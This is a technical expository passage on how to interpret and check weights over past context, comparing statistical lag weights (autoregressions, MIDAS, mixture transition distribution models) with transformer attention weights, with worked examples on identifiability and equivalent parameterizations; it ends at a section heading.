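# Interpreting and checking learned weights over past context in sequence models

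## What a weight on an earlier input is

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series, such as daily temperatures, share prices or the words of a sentence, from earlier items. The earlier items it can use for a prediction are its context. Many sequence models compute explicit weights over the context, which are numbers that multiply the earlier items, or vectors representing them, before the model adds them up. Statisticians have fitted such weights for about a century. Large language models compute far more of them, through a mechanism called attention. In both fields, people tend to read a large weight as a sign that the earlier item mattered, and much research has examined when that reading is justified.

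### A forecast from three observations

Suppose a forecaster predicts a day's temperature from the three days before it by the rule

$$\hat y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \phi_3 y_{t-3}.$$

With $c = 2$, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and temperatures of 20, 18 and 10 degrees (latest first), the forecast is 2 + 10 + 5.4 + 1 = 18.4 degrees. Each $\phi$ is a lag weight, which determines how strongly the observation a fixed number of steps back affects the prediction. Statisticians call the whole rule an autoregressive model. *Autoregressions*, in the documentation of the Python statistics library statsmodels, gives the general form, which allows any number of lags and adds a random error.

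The statistician Udny Yule proposed an early model of this kind in 1927. *Autoregressive Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a version in which each value equals a constant, plus $2\cos\omega$ times the previous value, minus the value before that, plus noise. So a lag weight can be negative. The form of a model can also fix a weight in advance. Here the weight two steps back is always −1, so only $\omega$, the mean and the size of the noise have to be estimated from data.

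Whatever the form doesn't fix must be estimated from data, and estimates have error. *Distributed Lag Models*, a chapter of another time-series textbook, uses data from Baltimore for 1987 to 2005 to relate daily mortality to the temperature on the same day and on each of the previous fourteen days. The same-day weight is 0.0506, with a standard error of 0.0108 (the standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another). The weight for the day before is −0.0138, with a standard error of 0.0142, so even its sign is uncertain.

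If the input to a model like this rises by one unit for a single day and then returns to zero, the expected outcome changes by the first lag weight on that day, by the second on the next day, and so on. Statisticians call this sequence the impulse response.

### How an attention head computes its weights

Attention also ends in a weighted sum. Translation networks used to compress each source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to avoid this bottleneck. Its network kept a vector for every source word and, for each word of the translation, computed new weights over those vectors and summed the weighted vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, which relies on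 attention alone to carry information between positions and is the standard architecture for large language models.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call attention "really just a weighted sum of context vectors", with complications in how the model computes the weights and what it sums. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and in the simplest design adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position. The result at position $i$ is the vector $x_i$.

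An attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights, multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V.$$

The query $q_i$ serves when position $i$ is the one gathering information. The key $k_i$ serves when some other position compares its query with position $i$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what position $i$ then passes on. To compare position $i$ with an earlier position $j$, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply entry by entry, then add) and divides by the square root of their length $d_k$:

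$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The division is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Long vectors therefore produce large scores, which they suspect push the next step, the softmax, into a region where training signals become extremely small.

A model that predicts the next token must not look at tokens further on, so the head applies a causal mask: it sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every $j$ after $i$. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. The masked positions get exactly zero. What the head returns is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

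$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight.

### One head over three tokens

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a head processes the tokens "what", "a" and "waste". Its queries and keys have four entries, and its value vectors have two. The query of "waste" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "what", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "a" and (1, 0, 1, 1) for "waste" itself.

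The three dot products are 2, 0 and 4. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Now let the value vectors be (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, −1). The head returns

$$0.245\,(2, 0) + 0.090\,(0, 4) + 0.665\,(1, -1) = (1.155,\ -0.305).$$

Let the query at the position of "a" be (0, 2, 0, 0). Its dot products with the first two keys are both 2, and the mask removes the third, so each of the two permitted tokens gets half the weight.

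| Position that attends | Weight on "what" | Weight on "a" | Weight on "waste" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what" | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| "a" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, 2) |
| "waste" | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | (1.155, −0.305) |

The largest weight in the table is the 1 in the top row, but it gives no information about "what", because the first token can attend only to itself and the weights must sum to one. An attention weight is always a share of that total, so a position can get a large weight because the other positions have low scores.

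### Many heads, many layers

A transformer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between tokens. The original model had eight heads per layer. Its queries, keys and values each had 64 entries, and the vector at each position had 512. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies them by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the vector already at that position. A small feedforward network then transforms each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin stress that attention is the only component that brings in information from other positions.

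The original transformer stacks six such layers, and some large language models stack 96 or more. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax, separate from the one that computes attention weights, converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

In a model with several layers, heads after the first layer attend to vectors that already mix information from several words. The vector at "waste", for example, already contains something of "what" and "a" when a second-layer head attends to it. For this reason, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, object to pictures that present attention between vectors as attention between words. Each head also computes its own weights. A causal model with six layers of eight heads, run on 100 tokens, computes 5,050 unmasked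 weights per head and 242,400 in all, so a single value for "the" attention on a word is either one of these weights or an average over many.

### Estimated once, or computed every time

In the temperature forecast, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same whatever the weather. The university lecture notes *Attention Mechanism and Transformers* introduce attention as a departure from this, because the network learns how to generate weights from the input, while an ordinary layer learns the weights themselves. After training, the matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ in a head are fixed. The attention weights are computed from these matrices and the input, and Brunner and colleagues emphasise that they are "not model parameters".

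Replacing "what" in the worked example with a token whose key is (3, 1, 0, 0) raises the score at that position from 1 to 3 and the weight from 0.245 to 0.705. The weight of "waste" falls from 0.665 to 0.259, even though its query, key and value are unchanged.

For this reason, attention weights don't have the direct meaning that lag weights do. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, compares attention with vector autoregressions, which forecast several series at once using a matrix of coefficients for each lag. It warns against reading attention weights as impulse responses. An impulse response is how the outcome moves when one input jumps by a unit. In an attention head, such a jump changes both the key and the value at that position, and through the softmax it also changes every other position's weight, so no single $\alpha_{ij}$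 gives the size of the effect.

The two kinds of model are still closely related. *Linear Transformers as VAR Models* (2025) starts from linear attention, a variant without the softmax, in which the output at step $t$ is the sum over earlier positions of $(q_t \cdot k_i)\,v_i$. With vectors written as rows, each term equals the matrix $v_i^{\top} q_t$ applied to the key $k_i^{\top}$. The output is therefore a vector autoregression on the keys, with one coefficient matrix for each earlier position, except that the model computes new matrices at every step.

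Lag weights and attention weights also differ in where uncertainty enters. A lag weight estimates something in the world, such as how mortality responds to yesterday's heat, and its standard error measures how well the data determine it. An attention weight is an intermediate result of a calculation. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print it exactly, up to rounding error, and it needs no standard error because the model did multiply that value vector by 0.665. The weight is exact only for one model on one input, since training on other data would have produced different matrices and therefore different weights.

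### From a large weight to a reason

Researchers have interpreted the weights as importance since they introduced them. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs as a grid of grey squares, with source words along one side and translated words along the other, and took the bright squares to show which source positions "were considered more important". In their plot for "European Economic Area", the French word "zone" correctly lines up with "Area". Bilingual readers can check such alignments independently because they know which words translate which. Vaswani and colleagues hoped more generally that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models".

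*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives an example where no such check exists. A network classifies a film review as negative, with an output of 0.01. The reviewer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to leave or go to sleep, and ends by calling the film a waste of time. A heat map that colours each word by its attention weight shows "waste" in a strong colour. Jain and Wallace remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the output.

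That conclusion relies on several assumptions. The heat map shows only that the network multiplied the vector at the position of "waste" by a large number. The conclusion assumes that this vector represents the word alone, but the network had already processed the review in both directions before computing any attention, so the vector at each position also carries some information about neighbouring words. It also assumes that the weighted vector pushed the result towards "negative". Finally, the word "because" implies that the verdict would have been different, or at least less firm, without that vector.

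The step is easy to miss because "waste" is the word a person would point to. That makes the explanation plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. Researchers have long disputed whether such heat maps are also faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network used.

### Three questions about a weight

*Is the weight uniquely determined, and by what?* A weight can be uniquely determined by one source of information but not by another. For a lag weight the source is usually a data set. For an attention weight it may be the output of the head. Suppose that in the worked example "a" had the same value vector as "what", (2, 0). The two tokens have a combined weight of 0.335, and the head would return the same output however that weight was split between them. The running model contains a definite split, 0.245 and 0.090, but nobody could recover it from the output. A quantity is identifiable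 from a source of information if that source determines it uniquely.

*Does the model's output depend on the weight?* Jain and Wallace ask whether different attention weights, and so a different heat map, would necessarily have led to a different prediction. A head's output can uniquely determine its weights even when those weights have little effect on the prediction. With the original three value vectors, only one set of weights that sum to one gives the output (1.155, −0.305). Yet if later layers multiply this output by something close to zero, large changes in the weights will barely change the prediction. The effect of the weights depends on everything that comes after the head, so it can't be determined by examining the head alone.

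One task is to find which passage of the context produced a given output. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this context attribution and define it as scoring each part of the context, whether a document, sentence or word, by its importance to a particular generated response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds a case that newer models have made common, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning first and the passages to score include its own earlier text.

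A passage can lead a model to make a statement that the passage doesn't support. If a model misreads a sentence in a news article and writes something false, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but context attribution should return the misread sentence. If the statement came from the model's training rather than the article, no passage should score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose removing the passage and checking whether the response becomes less probable. This doesn't require inspecting attention weights, and the result includes the passage's effects through every head and layer.

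## Constrained lag weights that the data can determine

In some statistical models, no amount of data can determine the lag weights, because different weights imply exactly the same behaviour of the series. Statisticians therefore restrict the weights. Some restrictions only choose one of several equivalent descriptions, while others rule out possible patterns of dependence and may be false.

### Identifiability and precision

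For each value of its parameters $\theta$, a statistical model gives a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over possible data sets. The parameters are identifiable from the data if distinct values give distinct distributions:

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \implies \theta = \theta'.$$

The condition concerns the distribution itself, which one could recover from unlimited data. It does not cover errors caused by having only a short series.

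Suppose, for example, that $y_t$ equals $ab\,x_{t-1}$ plus noise. The values $a = 2$, $b = 3$ give the same distribution as $a = 1$, $b = 6$, since both have the same product. More data would narrow down the product but would not help separate the two factors, so only the product $ab$ is identifiable.

Imprecise estimates have a different cause. The Baltimore regression in *Distributed Lag Models* relates deaths to the temperature on fifteen successive days, and neighbouring days tend to have similar temperatures. Only the occasions when one day was hot and the next cold can separate the weights of the two days, and such occasions are rare. Take a regression with just two lags, whose temperatures have variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$, with $n$ observations and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The estimates of one weight and of the sum of both weights have the variances

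$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2 (1-\rho^2)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_1 + \hat\beta_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n s^2 (1+\rho)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is 3.2 times what it would be with uncorrelated temperatures, while the standard error of their sum is about 28% smaller. The data therefore constrain the combined effect of the two days much more tightly than its division between them. Still, all these errors shrink as $n$ grows, and about ten times as much data would make up for the correlation. The individual weights are unidentifiable only if $\rho$ is exactly 1, because the two columns of data are then identical up to a constant and only the sum of the weights matters.

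The Baltimore estimates are consistent with this. The weights for the first and last of the fifteen days have standard errors of 0.0108, and the thirteen between them have standard errors of 0.0142 to 0.0146, probably because the end days have a close neighbour on only one side. Only two of the fifteen weights are more than twice their standard error in magnitude, the one for the same day and the one for four days earlier (−0.0416). The sum of all fifteen, which the chapter calls the cumulative effect, is about −0.073. A sum near zero would suggest that hot days mainly bring forward deaths that would have occurred within the fortnight anyway, a hypothesis known as mortality displacement.

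### Weights that follow a curve

One response to correlated lags is to assume that the weights follow a simple curve, and to estimate the curve. The geometric lag, which the economist Leendert Koyck used in 1954, makes each weight a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before. It follows from a short equation:

$$y_t = c + \lambda y_{t-1} + \beta x_t + e_t, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Replacing $y_{t-1}$ by its own equation, then $y_{t-2}$ by its equation, and so on, gives

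$$y_t = \frac{c}{1-\lambda} + \beta\,(x_t + \lambda x_{t-1} + \lambda^2 x_{t-2} + \dots) + \text{accumulated noise}.$$

Two numbers, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, now determine an infinite series of weights. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.18, 0.108 and so on, and they sum to 1.25. But the weights must decline from the start and keep the same sign. The Baltimore estimates are positive for the same day and mostly negative afterwards, so a geometric lag fitted to them would hide the change of sign.

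The polynomial lag of Shirley Almon (1965) allows more shapes. It assumes that the weight at lag $k$ is a polynomial in $k$, for instance $\beta_k = \theta_0 + \theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2$. Putting this into the weighted sum of past inputs gives

$$\sum_k \beta_k x_{t-k} = \theta_0 \sum_k x_{t-k} + \theta_1 \sum_k k\,x_{t-k} + \theta_2 \sum_k k^2 x_{t-k}.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary regression on three constructed variables, whatever the number of lags. *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions* (2019) describes this linearity as the method's main advantage, because standard techniques can then estimate the $\theta$s. *MIDAS-QR with 2-Dimensional Structure* (2024) also requires the last weight to be near zero and the curve to approach it smoothly. A cubic that meets both requirements exactly at lag $K$ has the form $(K-k)^2(a + bk)$, which leaves only $a$ and $b$ to estimate. *High-frequency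 Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2025) uses such a cubic for a weekly indicator.

The estimates become more precise because each parameter of the curve is estimated from the data for all the lags together. But the unrestricted weights were already identifiable unless some columns were exact linear combinations of others. Koyck's and Almon's restrictions compensate for limited data by assuming a shape for the weights, and if that assumption is wrong, more data will not correct the error.

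### A slope times weights that sum to one

The shortage is worst when the input arrives much more often than the outcome. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, consider a monthly outcome that depends on six months of daily data. At 22 trading days a month, this makes 132 lag weights. *Estimation of MIDAS Regressions with Errors-in-the-Variables* (2026) still gives this multiplication of parameters as the reason for replacing free weights by a function of a few parameters. The mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression has the form

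$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \sum_{k} w_k(\theta)\, x_{t-k/m} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sum_k w_k(\theta) = 1,$$

where $m$ is the number of input observations per period of the outcome. The slope $\beta_1$ measures the overall effect of the past input, and the weights $w_k$ divide it among the lags.

Without the condition on the sum, the data could not determine the slope and the weights separately, because only their products affect the model's output. Suppose the effects of three successive days are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. A slope of 2 with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives these effects, and so does a slope of 4 with weights (0.25, 0.15, 0.1). If the weights must sum to one, only the slope of 2 remains. A restriction that picks one set of parameter values from those that give the same model is called a normalization. Ghysels and colleagues point out that their normalization isn't strictly necessary,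 since a forecaster needs only the products. *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions* leaves the Almon weights unnormalized and adds them up afterwards to get the overall effect.

A common choice for the weights is the exponential Almon lag. With two parameters it is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{\theta_1 l + \theta_2 l^2}}.$$

The exponentials alone don't add up to a fixed total, as *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) notes, so the formula divides by their sum. This is the softmax of an attention head whose scores depend only on the lag. With $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$, all weights are equal. With $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = -0.25$ and four lags, the scores are 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0, and the weights are 0.266, 0.342, 0.266 and 0.126, a hump that peaks at the second lag. Since the weights can fall almost to zero,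 the estimate of $\theta$ also determines how far back the dependence reaches, so there is no need to choose between 66 and 67 daily lags.

But the exponentials also make every weight positive, which normalization doesn't require. Ghysels and colleagues want positive weights because they mainly forecast volatility, the size of price swings, which can't be negative. For mortality and temperature, the same formula would force the effects on all fifteen days to have the same sign. Even if negative weights were allowed, normalization would exclude the case where effects at different lags cancel exactly, as complete mortality displacement implies. The slope would have to be zero in that case, which would remove the effect at every lag.

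How much structure to impose depends on the data. The study of carbon dioxide emissions restricts its weekly indicator but leaves the lags of its monthly and quarterly indicators free. It cites earlier findings that unrestricted lags do better when the sampling frequencies are close.

### Mixing over past states

Many series consist of categories, such as wet and dry days or the four letters of DNA, and categories cannot meaningfully be multiplied by lag weights and summed. The general model for such data is a Markov chain of order $m$, which has a separate set of probabilities for the next state after every possible sequence of $m$ states. With $q$ states it has $q^m(q-1)$ free parameters, which for DNA is 48 at order 2 and 3,072 at order 5.

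Lèbre and Bourguignon (2008), in *An EM algorithm for estimation in the Mixture Transition Distribution model*, show by simulation that 5,000 letters can be too few to estimate a Markov chain of order 5 well. They drew 1,000 sequences of that length from a randomly chosen chain of order 5 and fitted chains of orders 2 to 6 to each. The chain of order 2 came closest to the true distribution, even though it ignored three of the five relevant lags.

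In 1985 the statistician Adrian Raftery proposed the mixture transition distribution (MTD) model, which gives each lag one weight. Let $Q(i, j)$ be the probability of moving to state $j$ after state $i$. The model sets

$$P(x_t = j \mid x_{t-1} = i_1, \dots, x_{t-m} = i_m) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, Q(i_g, j), \qquad \lambda_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \lambda_g = 1.$$

In their paper on *hdMTD*, a software package for these models, Gripp, Iacobelli and colleagues (2025) describe the formula as a two-step draw. The first step picks lag $g$ with probability $\lambda_g$. The second draws the next state from the matrix row for the state at that lag. The weights multiply vectors, as in an attention head, but here the vectors are rows of probabilities and each $\lambda_g$ stays the same at every position in the sequence.

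Raftery's version uses one matrix $Q$ for all lags, so each additional lag adds only one parameter. Heiner and Kottas (2019), in *Estimation and selection for high-order Markov chains*, describe a popular extension that gives every lag its own matrix $Q_g$. This lets lags have opposite effects, so that rain yesterday can make rain today more likely while rain a week ago makes it less likely, but it also makes the weights unidentifiable.

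### Why a matrix per lag is too many

For two lags and four states, the extended model has one free weight and two matrices with twelve free entries each, 25 parameters in all. Lèbre and Bourguignon show that 21 are enough. Their argument starts by changing the state at lag $g$ from $i$ to $i'$ and leaving all other states alone. The probability of the next state $j$ then falls by

$$\lambda_g \left[ Q_g(i, j) - Q_g(i', j) \right].$$

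This drop is a difference between two transition probabilities, which enough data would determine. The data therefore determine each product of a weight and a difference between rows. Reconstructing every transition probability requires these products and the probabilities after one reference sequence, such as "aa" for DNA. The reference sequence contributes three free numbers and each of the two lags contributes nine, for a total of 21.

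The four surplus parameters correspond to a change that nobody could detect, because it leaves every transition probability the same. After multiplying each matrix by its weight, we can add the same four numbers to every row of the first product and subtract them from every row of the second, as long as no entry becomes negative. If the four numbers don't add up to zero, this moves weight from one lag to the other. Lèbre and Bourguignon give an example for DNA in which weights of (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8), each with suitable matrices, produce the same sixteen rows of transition probabilities.

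The smallest case has two states, 0 and 1, and two lags. Let the chance of state 1 depend on the last two states as follows.

| State at lag 1 | State at lag 2 | Chance of state 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

At least three sets of weights reproduce the table exactly. The middle columns below give the chance of state 1 when the state at the given lag is 0 and when it is 1.

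| Version | Weights (lag 1, lag 2) | Lag 1: after 0, after 1 | Lag 2: after 0, after 1 | Weight times difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix per lag | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Matrix per lag | (0.2, 0.8) | 0, 1 | 0.375, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| One shared matrix | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1 |

For the sequence with a 1 at lag 1 and a 0 at lag 2, the first set gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, and the third gives 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. The three sets also agree with each other on each of the other three sequences.

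Someone who read the weights as importance would conclude from the first set that the latest state matters four times as much as the one before, and from the second set the reverse, even though both sets give the same model. With a matrix per lag, any weight on lag 1 from 0.2 to 0.9 can give this model. The weight can't be lower than 0.2 because its product with the difference between two probabilities must be 0.2, and that difference is at most 1. The same argument for lag 2 gives the upper bound. The last column of the table shows that in all three sets, changing the latest state from 0 to 1 raises the chance of state 1 by 0.2, and changing the state before it raises the chance by 0.1.

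When both lags share one matrix, the weights are no longer free, because each product is a weight times the same difference $D$ between the rows. Since the weights sum to one, the products sum to $D$, so $D$ = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Dividing each product by 0.3 gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. After two 0s, both lags use the same row, so the chance of state 1 is 0.3 in that row and 0.3 + $D$ = 0.6 in the other.

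The surplus parameters also cause practical problems. A fitting algorithm will return one of many equally good sets of parameter values, depending on where it starts. Lèbre and Bourguignon compared their own algorithm with an earlier one on the song of the wood pewee, which has three distinct phrases. They judged it unreasonable to compare the fitted weights directly, so they converted both fits into transition probabilities and compared those. Criteria that penalize a model for its number of parameters will penalize it too much if they count 25 parameters when the data can determine only 21.

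### Unique weights without a shared matrix

A convention can restore uniqueness without forcing the lags to share a matrix. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017), in *Granger Causality Networks for Categorical Time Series*, add an intercept, which has its own weight and a set of probabilities that don't depend on the past. They wrote their model for several series, but Heiner and Kottas apply the same idea to several lags of one series. The convention is to move as much probability as possible into the intercept. For each lag $g$ and possible next state $j$, one subtracts the smallest value of $\lambda_g Q_g(i, j)$ over the past states $i$ from all of those values and adds it to the intercept. Tank and colleagues prove that every MTD distribution has exactly one description in this reduced form.

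In the two-state example, the first set of weights gives lag 1 the products 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for next state 1, and 0.6 and 0.4 for next state 0. Subtracting the smaller value of each pair leaves 0 and 0.2 for state 1, and 0.2 and 0 for state 0. The remaining total is 0.2 for either past state, and this is the new weight of lag 1. The same steps give lag 2 a weight of 0.1 and the intercept a weight of 0.7. The other two sets lead to the same weights, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

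So the latest state can have a weight of 0.8, 0.2 or 2/3 in the same process, and a weight is meaningful only together with the rule that made it unique. Under Tank and colleagues' rule, the intercept absorbs everything that is independent of the past, and a lag's weight is the probability mass that the lag then accounts for. They obtain this weight by minimizing a fitting criterion with an added penalty on the lag terms but not on the intercept. Even a small penalty favours the fit with the largest intercept among equally good fits.

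With more than two states, even this weight can exceed the effect of the lag. Consider a single lag with three states and rows (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). The smallest value for each next state is 0, so nothing moves to the intercept and the lag keeps a weight of 1. Yet switching from one past state to another shifts only half of the probability. Ost and Takahashi (2023), in *Sparse Markov Models for High-dimensional Inference*, use a measure that avoids this, the oscillation of a lag:

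$$\delta_g = \lambda_g \max_{i, i'} \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \left| Q_g(i, j) - Q_g(i', j) \right|.$$

It is the largest amount of probability that a change at lag $g$ alone can shift. In the three-state example it is 0.5, and in the two-state example it is 0.2 for lag 1 and 0.1 for lag 2. Because it consists of the products that the data determine, it has the same value in every equivalent description of the process.

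Ost and Takahashi look for the relevant lags by comparing how often each state follows pasts that differ at only one lag. In their simulations, this generally worked better than fitting an MTD model by a classical method and keeping the lags with the largest weights. This may be partly because the weights are unidentifiable, though the classical fit also has to estimate many irrelevant lags. In a daily record of whether it rained, their method found a dependence on the weather about a year earlier that two competing methods missed.

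### When the past has no effect

A restriction that normally makes the weights in a MIDAS regression unique fails when the slope is zero, because the weights then drop out of the equation and every value of $\theta$ gives the same distribution of the data. Ghysels and colleagues warn that this complicates testing whether the input matters at all, since the test statistic no longer has its usual distribution. They note that regressions on sums over the last day, week or month avoid the problem because they have one coefficient for each sum and no separate weights.

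In the MTD model with a shared matrix, the data also cannot determine the weights when the rows of the matrix are identical. If both rows are (0.7, 0.3), the chance of state 1 is 0.3 after every past, and weights of (0.9, 0.1) fit as well as (0.1, 0.9). Lèbre and Bourguignon describe this version as having a unique parameter value for every distribution, but that claim needs an exception for identical rows. Heiner and Kottas state that a weight of zero always means the lag has no effect, but a lag with no effect must have a weight of zero only if the rows differ. The reduced form with an intercept avoids this ambiguity in the weights because it gives every lag a weight of zero when the past is irrelevant, though the matrix multiplied by that zero is still undetermined.

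The weights become hard to estimate before the effect vanishes completely. Suppose the products in the two-state example were 0.002 and 0.001. The shared-matrix weights would still be 2/3 and 1/3, and still identifiable. But even with a million observations, each product would have a standard error of about 0.001, so the estimated weights could take almost any value.

### When the restriction is false

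Lag weights can also be unique but misleading if the model is wrong. Suppose that, in the two-state table, a 1 at lag 1 instead raises the chance of state 1 by 0.2, and a 1 at lag 2 lowers it by 0.1. The chances for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) could be 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. A model with a matrix per lag can reproduce this, but a shared matrix can't, because it forces a 1 at either lag to change the chance of state 1 in the same direction. Fitted by maximum likelihood to a long enough series, the shared-matrix model puts a weight of 1 on lag 1 and 0 on lag 2. This answer is unique, but it misses the effect of the state two steps back, and more data won't correct it.

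Every version of the MTD model considered so far also assumes that the effects of the lags add up. Heiner and Kottas stress this limitation and propose an extension in which pairs or larger groups of lags can act together. Suppose, for example, that the chance of state 1 is 0.9 if the last two states differ and 0.1 if they are the same. Together, those two states predict the next one with 90% accuracy, but knowing only one of them leaves both outcomes equally likely. The best-fitting additive model gives state 1 a chance of 0.5 whatever the past. If the lags share a transition matrix, its rows are then identical, so the weights are undetermined. With an intercept, both lags get a weight of zero.

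A false restriction can still be useful for forecasting. Ghysels, Kvedaras and Zemlys (2016), in *Mixed Frequency Data Sampling Regression Models*, simulated a MIDAS regression and fitted it with unrestricted weights, with weights restricted to the correct curve, and with weights restricted to an incorrect one. The correct curve improved precision, and even the incorrect one could help when the unrestricted model had few observations per parameter. Good forecasts from a restricted model are therefore weak evidence that its weights are right.

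Comparing the restricted fit with a freer one is a better check if there is enough data to estimate the freer model. For the process that depends on whether the last two states differ, a full chain of order 2 has only four probabilities to estimate, and a few hundred observations would reveal the pattern. For DNA with five lags, the same comparison would require estimating the 3,072 parameters that the MTD model was meant to avoid.

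## Different parameters that give the same model

In an MTD model with a matrix for every lag, the weights are arbitrary because different weights can give the same probabilities. Transformers also have surplus parameters, but most of the ways to change their parameters without changing the model leave every attention weight the same. The weights themselves are arbitrary in some other models, including an ordinary autoregression with two lags.

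### Rewriting queries and keys

The dot product of a query and a key, written out in terms of the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i\, W^Q (W^K)^{\top} x_j^{\top}.$$

The learned matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ affect the scores only through the product $W^Q (W^K)^{\top}$. For any invertible $d_k \times d_k$ matrix $S$, replacing $W^Q$ with $W^Q S$ and $W^K$ with $W^K (S^{-1})^{\top}$ gives the product $W^Q S S^{-1} (W^K)^{\top}$, which equals the original. Every score and attention weight therefore stays the same on every input.

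In the earlier example, the query of "waste" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "what", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "a" and (1, 0, 1, 1) for "waste". Let $S$ add the first entry of each query to its second entry. The matching change subtracts the second entry of each key from its first. The query becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), and the keys become (0, 1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1). The dot products are still 2, 0 and 4, but "what" now has the key that "a" had before. A key therefore can't be interpreted without the queries that the head compares it with.

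### Rewriting values, outputs and scores

Let $W^O$ be the block, for one head, of the matrix that the layer applies to the heads' joined outputs. The head then adds to the vector at position $i$ the amount

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V W^O.$$

Here too, the output depends only on a product, $W^V W^O$. For any invertible matrix $T$ of the right size, replacing $W^V$ with $W^V T$ and $W^O$ with $T^{-1} W^O$ leaves the output unchanged. If $T$ doubles every entry of the value vectors, the head in the example returns (2.31, −0.61) instead of (1.155, −0.305), and the halved $W^O$ undoes the change. The length of a value vector is therefore meaningful only together with $W^O$.

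The softmax allows a third change. Adding the same number $c$ to all the scores at one position multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} + c}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im} + c}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so scores of 11, 10 and 12 give the same weights as 1, 0 and 2. Some implementations of attention add a learned vector $b$, called a bias, to every key, and it has no effect for this reason. It adds $q_i \cdot b / \sqrt{d_k}$ to each score at position $i$, which is the same amount for all earlier positions. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves this and finds in small training runs that the training signal for the key bias is numerically zero. A bias on the queries does affect the weights, because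 its dot product with the keys differs from one position to the next. Since the weights sum to one, a bias on the values adds the same vector whatever the weights are, so it can be merged with the bias at the end of the layer.

Reordering the heads of a layer also gives the same model. None of these rewritings changes the attention weights within a head, so two equivalent copies of a model produce the same heat maps, though possibly in a different order.

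### Counting the undetermined parameters

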